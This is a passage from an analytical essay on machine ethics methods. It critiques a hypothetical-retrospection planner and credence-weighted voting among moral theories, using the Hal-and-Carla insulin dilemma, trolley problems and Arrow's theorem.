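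Their later model extends the method to policies and requires a precise account of what each moral consideration records. Each consideration has five parts, which the table lists for the two considerations in Hal's dilemma.

| Part | Welfare | Ban on law-breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Type of worth | A number | Yes (the law is broken) or no |
| Judgement of a step | −10 for each death | Yes if the step breaks the law |
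| Aggregation | Average of each step's worth plus the worth of what follows, weighted by probability | Yes if any possible outcome is a yes |
| Preference | Higher is better | No is better than yes |
| Consistency test | Two numbers match if they differ by less than a small amount ε | Two records match only if they are the same |

The consistency test has no moral meaning. The planner revises its estimates repeatedly, and the test tells it when they have stopped changing.

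In this model, a moral theory also specifies when one policy gives grounds for regretting another. The people responsible for the system then rank the theories, with lower numbers meaning higher priority. Theories can share a rank either because nobody prefers one to the other or because people are uncertain which is right.

### What additive worth requires

Because the planner works backwards, Kolker and colleagues assume that worth is additive. Suppose one set of immediate outcomes is better than another whatever follows, and one set of later prospects is better than another whatever comes first. Then the better outcomes followed by the better prospects must be better than the worse outcomes followed by the worse prospects.

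Expected utility meets this condition because gains add up. The yes-or-no record meets it only because the condition never applies. No immediate outcome is better than another regardless of what follows, since a later theft would make both records a yes.

Additivity gives the planner little protection because a rule can satisfy it so easily. The aim of giving Hal and Carla equal chances of a single dose also satisfies it trivially, since a later imbalance can always cancel an earlier one, yet planning backwards can discard the fairest plan. Additivity therefore can't replace the order-preserving condition that makes it safe to drop policies early.

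### One argument for each history

The method creates one argument for each history that a policy may produce. The argument states that it was right to use the policy from the starting state, and that it led to this history with this probability. By default the argument stands. An argument for another policy can attack it on behalf of a moral theory if the answer to two "critical questions" is yes:

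- Did this history violate the theory when the other history did not?
- Was this policy expected to violate the theory more than the other policy?

The first question is whether there is something to regret, and the second is whether the agent could have foreseen it. For welfare, these become whether the other history had higher utility and whether the other policy had higher expected utility.

With welfare and the law at the same rank, the choice is between "steal now" and "wait twice". "Wait, then steal" has already been eliminated because "steal now" dominates it on the yes-or-no record. Stealing has the higher expected utility (−5 against −8.4), so only histories of stealing can attack on welfare. The history in which Hal steals and both people live has a utility of 0 and attacks both histories in which Hal dies waiting. On the law, only histories of waiting can attack, and all three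 attack all four histories of stealing.

| Policy | History | Probability | Attack on welfare | Attack on the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal now | Both live | 0.60 | No | Yes |
| Steal now | Hal alone dies | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| Steal now | Carla alone dies | 0.15 | No | Yes |
| Steal now | Both die | 0.10 | No | Yes |
| Wait twice | Hal dies in the first hour | 0.60 | Yes | No |
| Wait twice | Hal dies in the second hour | 0.24 | Yes | No |
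| Wait twice | Hal lives | 0.16 | No | No |

If Hal steals and dies anyway, welfare gives no grounds for regret, because stealing was still his best chance.

When theories have different ranks, an attack fails if some higher-ranked theory prefers the policy under attack to the attacking policy. If the law ranks first, it blocks both attacks on waiting. If welfare ranks first, it blocks all the attacks on stealing. So when the theories are in strict order, no attack succeeds against the policy that strict priority would select.

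A policy's non-acceptability adds up the attacks that remain:

*N*(π) = Σ *P*(*h*) × (number of attacks on the argument for *h*),

where the sum covers every history *h* of the policy. The method chooses the policy with the lowest score. A score of 0 means that no outcome would justify regret, which is Hansson's ideal.

The score matters only when theories conflict. With expected utility alone, the best policy always scores 0 and every other policy scores more, because a policy with a lower average must have some history worse than some history of the better policy.

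Attacks also provide explanations. If Hal steals and Carla asks why he is open to criticism, the answer is that he could have foreseen that waiting would not break the law. This explanation is more informative than a weighted total, and people can check it afterwards.

### Counting probabilities or counting attacks

The formula is ambiguous in a way that affects the choice. Kolker and colleagues describe the score in words as the probability of an outcome with negative retrospection for each theory. Every history of stealing faces an attack on the law, so "steal now" scores 1. Waiting faces an attack whenever Hal dies, so "wait twice" scores 0.24 + 0.6 = 0.84, and Hal should wait. But the formula counts attacks, and three histories of waiting attack each history of stealing, so taken literally it gives 3 for stealing and 0.84 for waiting.

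Both readings favour waiting here, but the literal count depends on how finely we describe the options. Suppose Carla's house has four doors, and we treat stealing through each one as a separate policy. Each of these policies contains a history in which Hal steals and both people live, and each of those histories attacks waiting whenever Hal dies. The score for waiting rises to 4 × 0.84 = 3.36. The stealing policies don't attack one another, so each still scores 3. The literal count now implies that Hal should steal, although we have only divided stealing into four policies.

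The literal count also depends on a step before scoring, in which the planner merges histories that have the same worth. The two histories in which Hal dies waiting have the same worth, so merging them leaves waiting with two arguments instead of three and lowers the count for stealing from 3 to 2.

The probability reading is almost certainly what Kolker and colleagues intended. The diagram of the dilemma in their paper gives the scores as 1.0 and 0.84. Their pseudocode for the earlier single-act method marks each argument as either attacked or not, however many attacks it faces. (If two arguments attack each other on different theories, that pseudocode ignores both attacks, which would reduce the score for waiting to 0 and contradicts the paper's own worked example.) The documentation for the newer planner's code, sameysimon's *The Machine Ethics Hypothetical Retrospection (MEHR) Planner*,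 doesn't define the score.

The results of the planner's main experiment fit a score that counts each theory's objections to a history at most once, then adds across theories. Extra doors therefore don't change the score, but extra theories do. If the list contains two copies of the welfare theory, waiting scores 2 × 0.84 = 1.68 while stealing still scores 1, so Hal should steal. People could therefore help their view prevail by dividing it into several similar theories.

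### How other options change the score

Even on the probability reading, a policy's score depends on which alternatives are available. This is partly deliberate, because Hansson holds that choosing one option always means choosing it instead of another, so all assessments should be comparative. But the score depends on the alternatives more than this view requires.

Suppose that Hal's welfare and Carla's are two separate theories of equal rank, and that waiting now carries only a 0.35 chance that Hal dies. Stealing still carries a 0.25 chance of death for each of them. Stealing is better for Hal, so it attacks waiting in the cases where he dies. Waiting is better for Carla, so it attacks stealing in the cases where she dies. Stealing has the lower score, 0.25 compared with 0.35 for waiting, so Hal should steal.

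Hal might also have a more ruthless option, which is to take everything Carla has, so that he is certain to live and she is certain to die. This option scores 1, so Hal won't choose it. But it is better for him than a modest theft, so it attacks the modest theft in the cases where he dies. This raises the modest theft's score from 0.25 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, while waiting stays at 0.35. Hal should now wait instead of stealing, even though the only change is an added option that he won't choose.

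Hal would never have taken the ruthless option, so his regret at not taking it seems to carry little moral weight. A defender of the method could count attacks only from morally acceptable options, but the method is supposed to determine which options are acceptable.

### Regret about things the plan didn't cause

The score can also penalize a policy for events that the agent's choice did not affect. Suppose Hal first has to get home from the accident and has a 0.2 chance of dying on the way, whatever he plans to do afterwards. Welfare and the law have equal rank, and the risks at home are as before.

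If he plans to steal, he breaks the law only if he gets home, so the score is 0.8. If he plans to wait, he dies on the way with probability 0.2, or later with probability 0.8 × 0.84 = 0.672. All these deaths count toward the score, because they are worse than the history in which he steals and both people live, and stealing has the higher expected utility (−6 against −8.72). Waiting scores 0.2 + 0.672 = 0.872, so Hal plans to steal, which has the lower score. If he gets home safely, the scores are again 1 for stealing and 0.84 for waiting, so he waits.

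The ranking at the start no longer holds because of the deaths on the way home. These deaths would have happened under either plan, so they give Hal no reason to regret choosing one over the other. But the first critical question compares each history with every history of the other policy, including those that could not have occurred in the same circumstances. The model does not record which histories could occur in the same circumstances, so the method cannot exclude these comparisons.

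The yes-or-no record can also cause reversals, because it lets a remote risk switch off the ban. It isn't the cause here, since recording the probability of theft instead would give the same result.

### A score that ignores size

The two critical questions are whether one outcome or policy is better than another, not by how much. Waiting would still score 0.84 if it carried a 0.84 probability that a million people would all die, instead of one person. Stealing would still be certain to count as theft and score 1, so Hal should wait and leave the million at risk. A policy that is certain to breach an absolute ban can win only if the alternatives also score 1 or more.

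The library example in Kolker and colleagues' paper follows this pattern. An automated library can help a student revise by recommending a book it identified from other students' borrowing records. The student passes the test with probability 0.54 if the library recommends the book and 0.3 if it does not. If only passing matters, the library should recommend the book. When the researchers add a rule against misusing data, every outcome of recommending the book faces an attack, while not recommending it faces one only if the student fails, which has probability 0.7. The library should then not recommend the book. The conclusion would be the same if the student's life depended on the test.

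Ignoring size can also favour gambles. Suppose ten people need insulin and Hal can save all of them by stealing. One lawful plan would certainly save nine. Another would save all ten with probability 0.85 and nobody otherwise, which is 8.5 people on average.

| Plan | People saved, on average | Breaks the law | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal | 10 | Yes | 1 |
| Save nine for certain | 9 | No | 1 |
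| Gamble on saving all ten | 8.5 | No | 0.15 |

Saving nine always leaves one death that stealing would have prevented, so every outcome of that plan faces an attack. The gamble faces an attack only when it fails. It therefore has by far the lowest score, even though saving nine, the other lawful plan, dominates it.

The planner would avoid this result because it removes dominated policies before it calculates any scores. But stealing and saving nine would then tie, and the method provides no moral reason to choose between them. Removing dominated policies also removes some arguments that could have attacked the remaining policies, so it may change their scores.

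Hansson's own rule does account for the size of a regret, because *f* measures how seriously an option violates moral requirements. If *f* were only 0 for no attack and 1 for any attack, stealing and waiting would tie in Hal's original dilemma, because each has at least one outcome that faces an attack. Kolker and colleagues break such ties by adding up probabilities. This avoids having to judge how bad each outcome is, but it counts a slight regret the same as a terrible one.

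### How the planner works

The planner first finds the undominated policies and then scores them. It adapts a search method called AO*, which explores only the parts of a problem that look promising:

1. It begins with the starting state and a rough estimate, for each consideration, of the best worth achievable from every state and time.
2. It works backwards through the states it has explored, keeping only the undominated results and the actions that led to them.
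3. It adds the new states to which those actions lead, and repeats the process until no promising state remains unexplored and the estimates pass the consistency test.
4. It extracts the undominated policies and lists the worth and probability of each policy's histories.
5. It generates the attacks and returns a policy with the lowest non-acceptability.

Dominance here ignores the ranks of the theories, which are used only at the end, to block attacks. Keeping every undominated policy is slow, but Kolker and colleagues point out that the smaller sets used elsewhere in planning may leave out the policy with the lowest score.

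### Adding a goal and a budget

Most machines also have a task to complete, so Kolker and colleagues extend the model with goal states, a cost for every step and a budget. The planner discards every policy whose expected cost exceeds the budget. It then picks the remaining policy with the lowest non-acceptability, breaking ties by lowest expected cost. Kolker and colleagues assume that at least one policy within the budget has some chance of reaching the goal, and that every policy with no chance of reaching it exceeds the budget.

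The budget prevents "positive moral loops". For example, a system that manages a company's investments might find that the most ethical policy is to keep donating to charity until the company is bankrupt. If the system had to take the same action whenever it returned to the same state, it would have to donate either every time or never. In the model, actions can also depend on the time, so the system can donate for a while and then pursue its goal with the remaining money.

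This gives the budget priority over morality. The ethically compliant systems of Svegliato and colleagues put morality first and may return no policy. The planner here returns a policy whenever one fits the budget, however bad that policy is. If every policy within the budget involves wrongdoing, the score may not reveal it, because no innocent alternative remains as the basis for an attack.

### The experiment

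To test the planner, Kolker and colleagues made Hal's dilemma longer and more detailed. His delivery is 200 minutes away, or 20 ten-minute steps, and he dies with probability 0.6 in each step without insulin. He can wait or go to Carla's house. If he goes, there is a 0.2 chance that someone catches him, in which case he is arrested and has to wait. At the house he searches for the insulin, and he can still change his mind and leave. He can also give Carla money. A large sum covers the cost of the insulin with probability 0.7 and a small sum with probability 0.1. If he takes the insulin, Carla dies with probability 0.1 in each later step.

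The resulting problem has 286 combinations of state and time. Hal's welfare and Carla's are separate theories. One rule forbids all stealing, and another permits it with compensation. The researchers ran seven configurations of theories and ranks, five times each, on a 2020 laptop.

| Theories | Hal's plan | Carla's expected utility | Non-acceptability | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's welfare, equal rank | Steal | −1.10 | 0.109 | 44.5 |
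| Carla's welfare first, then Hal's | Wait | 0 | 0 | 44.7 |
| Hal's welfare first, then Carla's | Steal | −1.10 | 0 | 44.0 |
| Both, with a ban on stealing, equal rank | Steal | −1.10 | 0.237 | 59.2 |
| Both, with stealing allowed if compensated | Steal and leave the large sum | −1.10 | 0.147 | 57.7 |
| Carla's welfare, with a goal and budget | Steal, within the budget | −0.77 | 0 | 43.6 |
| Carla's welfare and a ban on stealing, with a goal and budget | Steal, within the budget | −0.77 | 0 | 58.0 |

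When Carla's welfare comes first, Hal has to wait at home, because any theft puts her at some risk. His near-certain death doesn't affect the score, since the theory about her welfare blocks every attack made on his behalf. A policy can therefore score 0 even when someone has grounds for complaint, as long as the ranking blocks every complaint. When Hal's welfare comes first, the theory about his welfare blocks the complaints made on Carla's behalf in the same way.

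The three scores above zero can be calculated by hand. The probability that Hal steals the insulin is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.128, because he has to avoid being caught and survive two steps. Carla must then survive 18 steps, and she dies with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 0.85. Without a ban, the score is the probability that Hal steals and Carla dies, which is 0.128 × 0.85 = 0.109. The ban adds the probability of theft, so the score becomes 0.109 + 0.128 = 0.237. With compensation, only the 30 per cent of thefts for which the money falls short count as violations, so the score is 0.109 + 0.3 × 0.128 = 0.147.

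The 0.109 seems to measure the outcomes in which Carla dies. Kolker and colleagues instead attribute it to the chance that Hal steals the insulin and dies anyway, but no other policy is better for Hal, so the second critical question rules out any attack on those grounds. They also say that stealing matches intuition because Hal's life is at greater risk. That is true before the theft, but the theft itself comes close to exchanging one life for another, since it saves Hal and leaves Carla with an 85 per cent chance of dying.

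The published table may misstate the rank of Carla's welfare in the run with compensation. It places her welfare below the other two theories. With that ranking, Hal's theory would block the attacks made on Carla's behalf, leaving a score of only 0.3 × 0.128, or about 0.038. The published score of 0.147 fits equal ranks.

### Why the ban makes so little difference

In the two-hour dilemma, an equally ranked ban on law-breaking was enough to make Hal wait. In the longer version, he plans to steal despite the ban, because he will probably die before he reaches the insulin. Planning to steal therefore carries only a 0.128 chance of theft, while planning to wait leads almost certainly to his death and scores almost 1.

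Hal would abandon this plan if he applied the method again after finding the insulin. Suppose he has avoided arrest and survived the first two steps. Taking the insulin now scores 1 for a certain theft and 0.85 for the risk to Carla, a total of 1.85, while going home to wait still scores just under 1. He would therefore leave without the insulin, having risked arrest to get it.

This is the same fault as in the journey home example. Hal's early death counts against the plan to wait, although he would have died just as early on his way to steal. The planner scores policies only once, at the start, so an agent that carried out its instructions would take the insulin. But at the moment of the theft, the agent could not defend it by the method's own standard.

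The two runs with a budget are the clearest case of missing alternatives. Each step uses 1 unit of a budget of 18.5, so waiting through all 20 steps exceeds the budget. Every remaining policy has some chance of theft. On the yes-or-no record, these policies all tie, no attack on the law is possible, and a plan to steal scores 0 even with an absolute ban in force.

### Limits on scale and on what counts

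The running times are short because the problem is small. Runs that included a rule about stealing took about 58 milliseconds, and the others took about 44. The search saved little work, exploring 243 of the 286 combinations in runs without costs and 271 in runs with them. Better initial estimates might help, but the main difficulty comes later.

The method compares the histories of every pair of policies, and the number of histories can grow exponentially with the number of steps. With two possible outcomes at each of 20 steps, a single policy has more than a million histories. Merging histories of equal worth helps only when there are many of them. Kolker and colleagues expect time and memory to grow exponentially, and recommend the planner for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny. They suggest looking only a few steps ahead or sampling histories at random. Sampling would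 estimate common regrets well, but could easily miss the rare disasters that Hansson's search is meant to find.

Another limit is that the method looks back only from the end of each history. Earlier events still affect a history's worth, so a theft in the first hour counts, but Hansson also wants judgements made from earlier points in the history. Suppose Hal takes Carla's insulin, she spends a frightening night without it, and he replaces it in the morning. If the final record shows two people alive and a debt repaid, the method includes no argument made from the middle of the night, when the theft would have been hardest to defend. A designer could add Carla's fear as a separate consideration, but only after recognising that it matters.

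Every theory that Kolker and colleagues tested also uses a single consideration. Their definition allows more than one, so a theory could in principle track both Hal's welfare and the law. Its designer would have to decide when a history that is better on one and worse on the other gives grounds for regret. That decision requires a weight, an order of priority or some other way of comparing the two, and how to compare them is the problem the method was supposed to solve.

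## Letting moral theories vote

When moral theories disagree about the best policy, an agent can give more influence to the theories it thinks are more likely to be right. The probability an agent assigns to a theory is its credence in that theory. For example, Hal might have a credence of 0.6 in a theory on which only welfare matters and 0.4 in one on which only obeying the law matters.

*Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment* (Baum and Slavkovik, 2025) distinguishes three tasks that people often conflate. Value aggregation combines an option's morally relevant features, such as its effects on Hal and on Carla, within one moral view. Uncertainty aggregation combines assessments across possible circumstances and across moral views, each weighted by its probability. Social aggregation combines the judgements of different people.

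Voting among theories is a form of uncertainty aggregation, although it borrows its methods from elections. It can't replace value aggregation, because each theory's ranking of the options has to exist before the vote. It is harder to separate from social aggregation, because the credences can come from a survey of the people concerned as well as from the designers' own beliefs, and Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) allow both in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Baum and Slavkovik warn that a survey only shifts the moral choices to deciding whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them.

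### Expected choiceworthiness

The most direct method is to average the theories' verdicts. Each theory gives each policy a number, its "choiceworthiness". The agent weights these numbers by their credence in each theory and picks the policy with the highest sum. Philosophers call this maximising expected choiceworthiness.

Suppose Hal has the credences above and the welfare theory assigns −10 to each death. The table shows the totals when the legal theory assigns −1 to a theft and when it assigns −10.

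| Policy | Theft counts −1 | Theft counts −10 |
|---|---|---|
| Steal now | −3.40 | −7.00 |
| Wait, then steal | −4.96 | −6.40 |
| Wait twice | −5.04 | −5.04 |

The ranking reverses even though the legal theory is the same in both columns. Fewer thefts are better according to the theory, but the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't fix the unit of its utility function. Hal's credences can't fix the unit either, because they measure how likely the theory is to be right, not how bad a theft is according to it.

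Ecoffet and Lehman show the same thing with a trolley that will hit *X* people unless the agent diverts it towards one person. Under utilitarianism, everyone harmed counts. Under a deontological theory, which judges acts by rules, only harm that the agent causes counts. If the agent gives the two theories equal credence and diverting the trolley scores −1 under the deontological theory, the agent should divert it when *X* is above 2. If diverting it scores −10, *X* has to be above 11. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore recommend averaging only for theories that share a scale, and a vote among the rest.

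### Two ways of voting

The vote follows a principle of "proportional say", under which a theory's influence depends on the agent's credence in it, not on the size of the numbers it uses. Every theory gets the same budget and buys votes at the same price, and the agent then multiplies each theory's votes by its credence in that theory.

If the budgets themselves were proportional to credence, splitting a theory could change the result. Suppose that *n* votes cost *n*², and that the budgets are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. Utilitarianism can buy √0.6, or about 0.77 votes, and deontology can buy √0.4, or about 0.63. If philosophers then distinguish two versions of deontology, each with a credence of 0.2, the two versions together can buy 2 × √0.2, or about 0.89 votes, and they win. Multiplying votes by credence, instead of budgets, avoids this. It also avoids the fault in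 hypothetical retrospection, where a second copy of a theory can change what Hal should do.

In Nash voting, a separate learning program represents each theory. At every step, each program votes for or against each available act, and the agent performs the act with the highest credence-weighted total. Each program's votes come out of a budget that must last the whole episode, and the program learns to use that budget to do as well as possible by its theory's standards. The intended result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no program could do better by changing only its own votes.

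Variance voting leaves no room for tactics, because it calculates the votes directly from each theory's assessment of the acts. In state *s*, a theory with credence *C* contributes

*C* × (*Q*(*s*, *a*) − μ(*s*)) ÷ σ

to the total for act *a*. Here *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the expected total choiceworthiness, by that theory's standards, if the agent does *a* now and follows the jointly chosen policy afterwards. The average of *Q* over the available acts is μ(*s*). To find σ, we take the variance of *Q* across the acts in each state, average it over the states the agent visits, and take the square root. If a theory's numbers all become ten times larger, so does σ, and the votes stay the same.

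### Four trolley problems

Ecoffet and Lehman tested both methods on small grids, with *X* between 1 and 10.

| Environment | What it tests | Nash voting | Variance voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic: the agent can divert the trolley towards one person | Whether higher stakes give a theory more influence | No, the higher credence always wins | Yes |
| Double: the agent can divert it towards two people or push a large man in front of it | Whether the agent will compromise | No | Yes, if the credences are similar |
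| Doomsday: the classic problem plus an act that harms 300 people | Whether an option that neither theory favours affects the choice | No | Yes, often |
| Guard: the agent must lie to a guard before it can push the man | Whether the agent avoids a pointless lie | Yes, with rare exceptions | Yes, with rare exceptions, if it learns in the right way |

The double problem illustrates how variance voting produces a compromise. Suppose *X* is 10, the credences are equal, and this is the only decision.

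| Act | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Utilitarian vote | Deontological vote | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | 0.83 | −1.37 | −0.27 |
| Divert towards two | −2 | −1 | 0.58 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −1.41 | 0.98 | −0.21 |

Diverting the trolley is not the best act on either theory, but it is close to the best on both. Under Nash voting, the program with the higher credence puts its whole budget on the act it ranks highest, and that act wins.

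Part of the trouble is that each program has too much information about the others. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the programs without identifying the opposing theory, the agent sometimes chose the compromise. Nash voting also became somewhat sensitive to the stakes when each episode contained two trolley problems and the programs had no advance information about how many people the second would endanger. The programs then saved votes if the first problem was minor.

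Variance voting responds to the stakes in the classic problem because σ is an average over many episodes, so a case with ten people on the track produces stronger utilitarian votes than a case with two. It has a serious limitation for moral dilemmas that arise only once. When an agent faces a single decision between two acts, each theory's votes are +1 and −1 before weighting, whatever is at stake, so the theory with the higher credence wins, as in Nash voting.

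The doomsday result occurs because the extra act greatly increases the spread of utilitarian scores, which shrinks the utilitarian vote on everything else. In a single decision with *X* at 10, the trolley is diverted only if the credence in utilitarianism is above 50 per cent. With the doomsday option available, that threshold rises to more than 77 per cent. Deleting options that every theory rejects would solve this case, but Ecoffet and Lehman point out that adding a theory that favours doomsday, even with a tiny credence, would bring the option back.

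These experiments are stronger evidence that the faults exist than of how common they are. Each result comes from a single training run. Nash voting often failed to converge, and for those runs Ecoffet and Lehman chose the plot they thought best represented the equilibrium.

### The lie to the guard

In the guard problem, lying makes no difference under utilitarianism. Under deontology it is wrong, though much less wrong than pushing the man. Lying and then not pushing him is therefore a poor policy on any view, because it saves nobody and doing nothing would have avoided the lie.

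An agent can still end up there if it learns the theories' values with Q-learning, a standard method that assumes the agent will take the best available act at every later step. With several theories, "best" means best according to the theory in question, so each theory's values are calculated as if that theory will control everything the agent does next. Researchers call this the illusion of control.

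Suppose that, after scaling and weighting, utilitarianism gives 2 votes for pushing the man, while deontology gives 4 votes against pushing him and 0.5 against the lie. At the first step, utilitarianism's vote for lying is 2, assuming the push will follow, and deontology's vote against it is 0.5, assuming the push won't follow, so the agent lies. At the second step, the push loses by 4 votes to 2, and the lie has achieved nothing.

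This is a failure of consistency over time. The vote for the lie depended on a plan to lie and push, but the agent abandons that plan one step later, although its credences are the same and it has learned nothing. The weights don't cause the failure, because if the agent had used them to compare whole policies from the start, doing nothing would have scored highest, at 0, with lying alone at −0.5 and lying and pushing at 2 − 4.5 = −2.5.

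Ecoffet and Lehman's remedy is to update each theory's value using the act that the joint policy will really take next:

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is adjusted towards *W*ᵢ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) + γᵢ*Q*ᵢ(*s*′, *a*′),

where *W*ᵢ is the choiceworthiness of the present step for theory *i*, *a*′ is that next act and γᵢ is the discount factor. Since the push would lose, lying has no utilitarian value, and the agent leaves the guard alone. In their tests, the pointless lie then occurred only in rare cases, which they attribute to imperfect training.

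### A vote that never settles

Variance voting is also circular. The policy determines which states the agent visits, those states determine σ, and σ helps determine the policy. Ecoffet and Lehman constructed a problem in which this process cycles forever.

Hal's dilemma can do the same. Suppose his credence is 0.48 in the welfare theory and 0.52 in the legal theory. If he plans to steal at once, he faces only one decision, so the legal theory wins by 0.52 to 0.48 and he should wait. But if he plans to wait, he may face a second decision, in which the options differ by only 1 unit of welfare instead of 3.4. This reduces the average spread of the welfare scores, which makes the welfare theory's vote in the first decision about 1.16 times as strong. The welfare theory then wins by 0.56 to 0.52, so he should steal at once, which returns him to the first case.

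The votes balance only if Hal decides by lot, with a slightly better than even chance of stealing. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest but did not test a learning method that can settle on a random policy, which would again leave the theft to chance.

### Arrow's theorem for considerations

The trouble with the doomsday option reflects a general limit on voting rules, which the economist Kenneth Arrow discovered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) notes that we can put criteria in the place of voters. Arrow's conditions then apply to a rule that turns the rankings given by several considerations into an overall ranking:

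- The rule works for any combination of rankings.
- It always produces a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- If every consideration ranks one policy above another, so does the overall ranking.
- There is no consideration whose strict preferences always prevail.
- The overall order of two policies depends only on how the considerations rank those two.

Arrow proved that if there are more than two policies, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails because it can produce a cycle. Suppose the ranking of three policies is A, B, C by welfare; B, C, A by fairness; and C, A, B by law. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one.

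Other proposals have different problems. Strict priority lets one consideration decide every comparison in which it ranks one policy above the other. The dominance rule leaves many pairs of policies unranked. The theorem doesn't apply to choosing a theory at random, with probability equal to its credence, because it covers only rules that don't use chance. But this method never selects a compromise that no theory ranks first, and it can be dangerous. If a theory with a credence of 0.1 per cent ranks doomsday first and the agent draws a theory at every step, the chance of disaster within 1,000 steps is about 63 per cent.

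The philosopher Susan Hurley objected that the first condition makes no sense for moral considerations. A voter can change their mind about two candidates, but a given moral value can rank two fully described options in only one way. Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, reply that we may not know in advance how a value ranks the options, so we still want a rule that works however it ranks them. Hurley's objection weakens the case for the first condition but doesn't remove the problem because, as they also point out, similar impossibility results hold for a single fixed set of assessments, provided the options are varied enough and nothing except those assessments affects the ranking.

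### What extra information helps

Arrow's rules use only rankings, so the natural remedy is to add information about how strongly each consideration favours one policy over another. But the economist Amartya Sen showed that the impossibility remains unless we can also compare those strengths between voters (here, the considerations), as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. *Multidimensional welfare aggregation* reaches a similar conclusion about the several dimensions of a person's welfare, finding that attractive rules depend partly on comparisons across them.

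Grading policies can also avoid the impossibility. If each policy gets a grade such as "good", "acceptable" or "terrible" on every consideration, the agent can rank policies by their middle grade, and a version of all five conditions holds when the number of considerations is odd. However, each grade has to mean the same thing for every consideration. If "terrible" covers both littering and murder on the legal scale but only deaths on the welfare scale, the impossibility can return.

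Hedden and Nebel examine a harder case in which the considerations are measured on different types of scale. We can count deaths, but perhaps we can only rank landscapes by beauty. A theorem by Anna Khmelnitskaya seems to show that no acceptable rule can combine such scales. One of its conditions is that the overall ranking must not change when we rescale the numbers for one group of considerations independently of the others.

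According to Hedden and Nebel, this condition fails to distinguish two kinds of change. If Hal's figure for a policy goes from −10 to −20, he may have switched to a smaller unit, or the policy may now kill twice as many people. A change of unit shouldn't affect the ranking, but twice as many deaths may. They therefore replace the numbers with the quantities the numbers stand for. A rule such as "one theft is half as bad as one death" then gives the same ranking whether we write a death as −10 or −100.

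This reply succeeds against the theorem, though Hedden and Nebel are clear that it doesn't tell us which rule to adopt. It shows that an exchange rate between thefts and deaths can make sense, but someone still has to defend a particular rate. Variance voting sets one automatically from the spread of the available options. However, it is hard to see why a theft should become less serious because the agent could also have started a catastrophe.

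### Credences that change with circumstances

So far each theory has had one credence for all situations. Szabo and Modgil (2025), in *Accounting for Context*, argue that credences should vary with the situation and even with the act. For example, a robot with little time to calculate can't predict consequences reliably, so it should give utilitarian verdicts less weight. It should also give rules less weight in situations their writers didn't foresee.

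In their example, a firefighting robot called FROBO is in a burning hospital in a country under blockade. It can save either a room of scarce insulin on the left or an unconscious patient on the right. The initial credences are 0.6 for utilitarianism and 0.4 for deontology. Saving the insulin scores 1 under utilitarianism and 0 under deontology, while saving the patient scores 0 under utilitarianism and 3 under deontology.

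FROBO can't tell how long the blockade will last, so Szabo and Modgil give the utilitarian verdict on the insulin a reliability of 0.1. In one version of their method, a theory's new weight is the smaller of its credence and its reliability. For the left room, the weights are 0.1 and 0.4, which become 0.2 and 0.8 after rescaling to sum to 1. The credences for the right room don't change. The left room then scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the right room scores 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so FROBO rescues the patient. It would have done so with the original credences too, since they give the left room a score of only 0.6.

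A second example has a more surprising result. Deontology gives way to a theory that follows rules where they exist and otherwise calculates consequences. Both theories now prefer the left room:

| Theory | Credence for left room | Score for left room | Credence for right room | Score for right room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | 0.6 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 |
| Rules first, then consequences | 0.4 | 4 | 0.87 | 3 |
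| Expected choiceworthiness | | 2.2 | | 2.61 |

The right room wins, although both theories rank it lower. Szabo and Modgil prove that this can happen under a broad class of methods. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every group reverses in the combined figures. At the University of California, Berkeley, each department admitted women at a higher rate than men, but the university admitted men at a higher rate overall. This happened because more women applied to departments that were hard to get into. Szabo and Modgil conclude that the reversal isn't necessarily a fault.

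The comparison explains the arithmetic but doesn't justify the choice, because the left room is better if either theory is right. Hedden and Muñoz, in *Dimensions of Value*, defend a stronger principle, that an option is better overall than any option it dominates. The result also depends on an arbitrary zero point. If we subtract 3 from both of the second theory's scores, it still rates the left room better by the same amount, but the left room now wins by 1 to 0.

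A better response to unreliable predictions is probably to change the predictions. If FROBO doubts that the blockade will last, the insulin has a lower expected value under utilitarianism, but FROBO doesn't need to change its credence in utilitarianism. Baum and Slavkovik distinguish uncertainty about the world from uncertainty about morality, which supports treating the two separately.

### Changing the weights midway

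Credences that depend on circumstances can also lead someone to abandon a plan. Suppose Hal starts with equal credences in the welfare and legal theories, and the legal theory assigns −4 to a theft, which amounts to a penalty of 4 units of welfare. "Wait twice" scores −8.4, "steal now" −9 and "wait, then steal" −9.6, so he waits. After an hour his need is so extreme that he doubts whether the rules against theft were meant for such a case, and his credence in the legal theory falls to 0.1. The penalty is now 4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.44. Stealing scores −5.44 and waiting −6, so he steals.

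He has ended up with "wait, then steal", which ranked last at the start and which no fixed penalty would rank first. If he had used the later penalty from the beginning, he would have stolen at once and had a much better chance of survival.

The result is worse for the law if Hal knows that he will change his mind, because he then can't count on himself to wait twice. His choice at the start is between stealing now at −9 and stealing later at −9.6, so he steals now, even though he gives the law enough weight to prefer waiting twice.

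If Hal's credence changes because he comes across a moral argument he couldn't have anticipated, he has good reason to revise his plan, and a rule that forbade this would be too rigid. But if the change follows predictably from his situation, he can allow for it in advance by attaching the penalty to the theft itself. A theft in the first hour then counts 4 and a theft in the second counts 0.44, whenever he makes the comparison. "Wait, then steal" scores −8 − 0.4 × 0.44, or about −8.18, and ranks first at the start. It still ranks first an hour later, when stealing scores −5.44 and waiting −6. The ranking now stays the same over time, but Hal has to accept from the outset that a theft becomes less serious after an hour's wait.

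## What a rule needs for its ranking to hold over time

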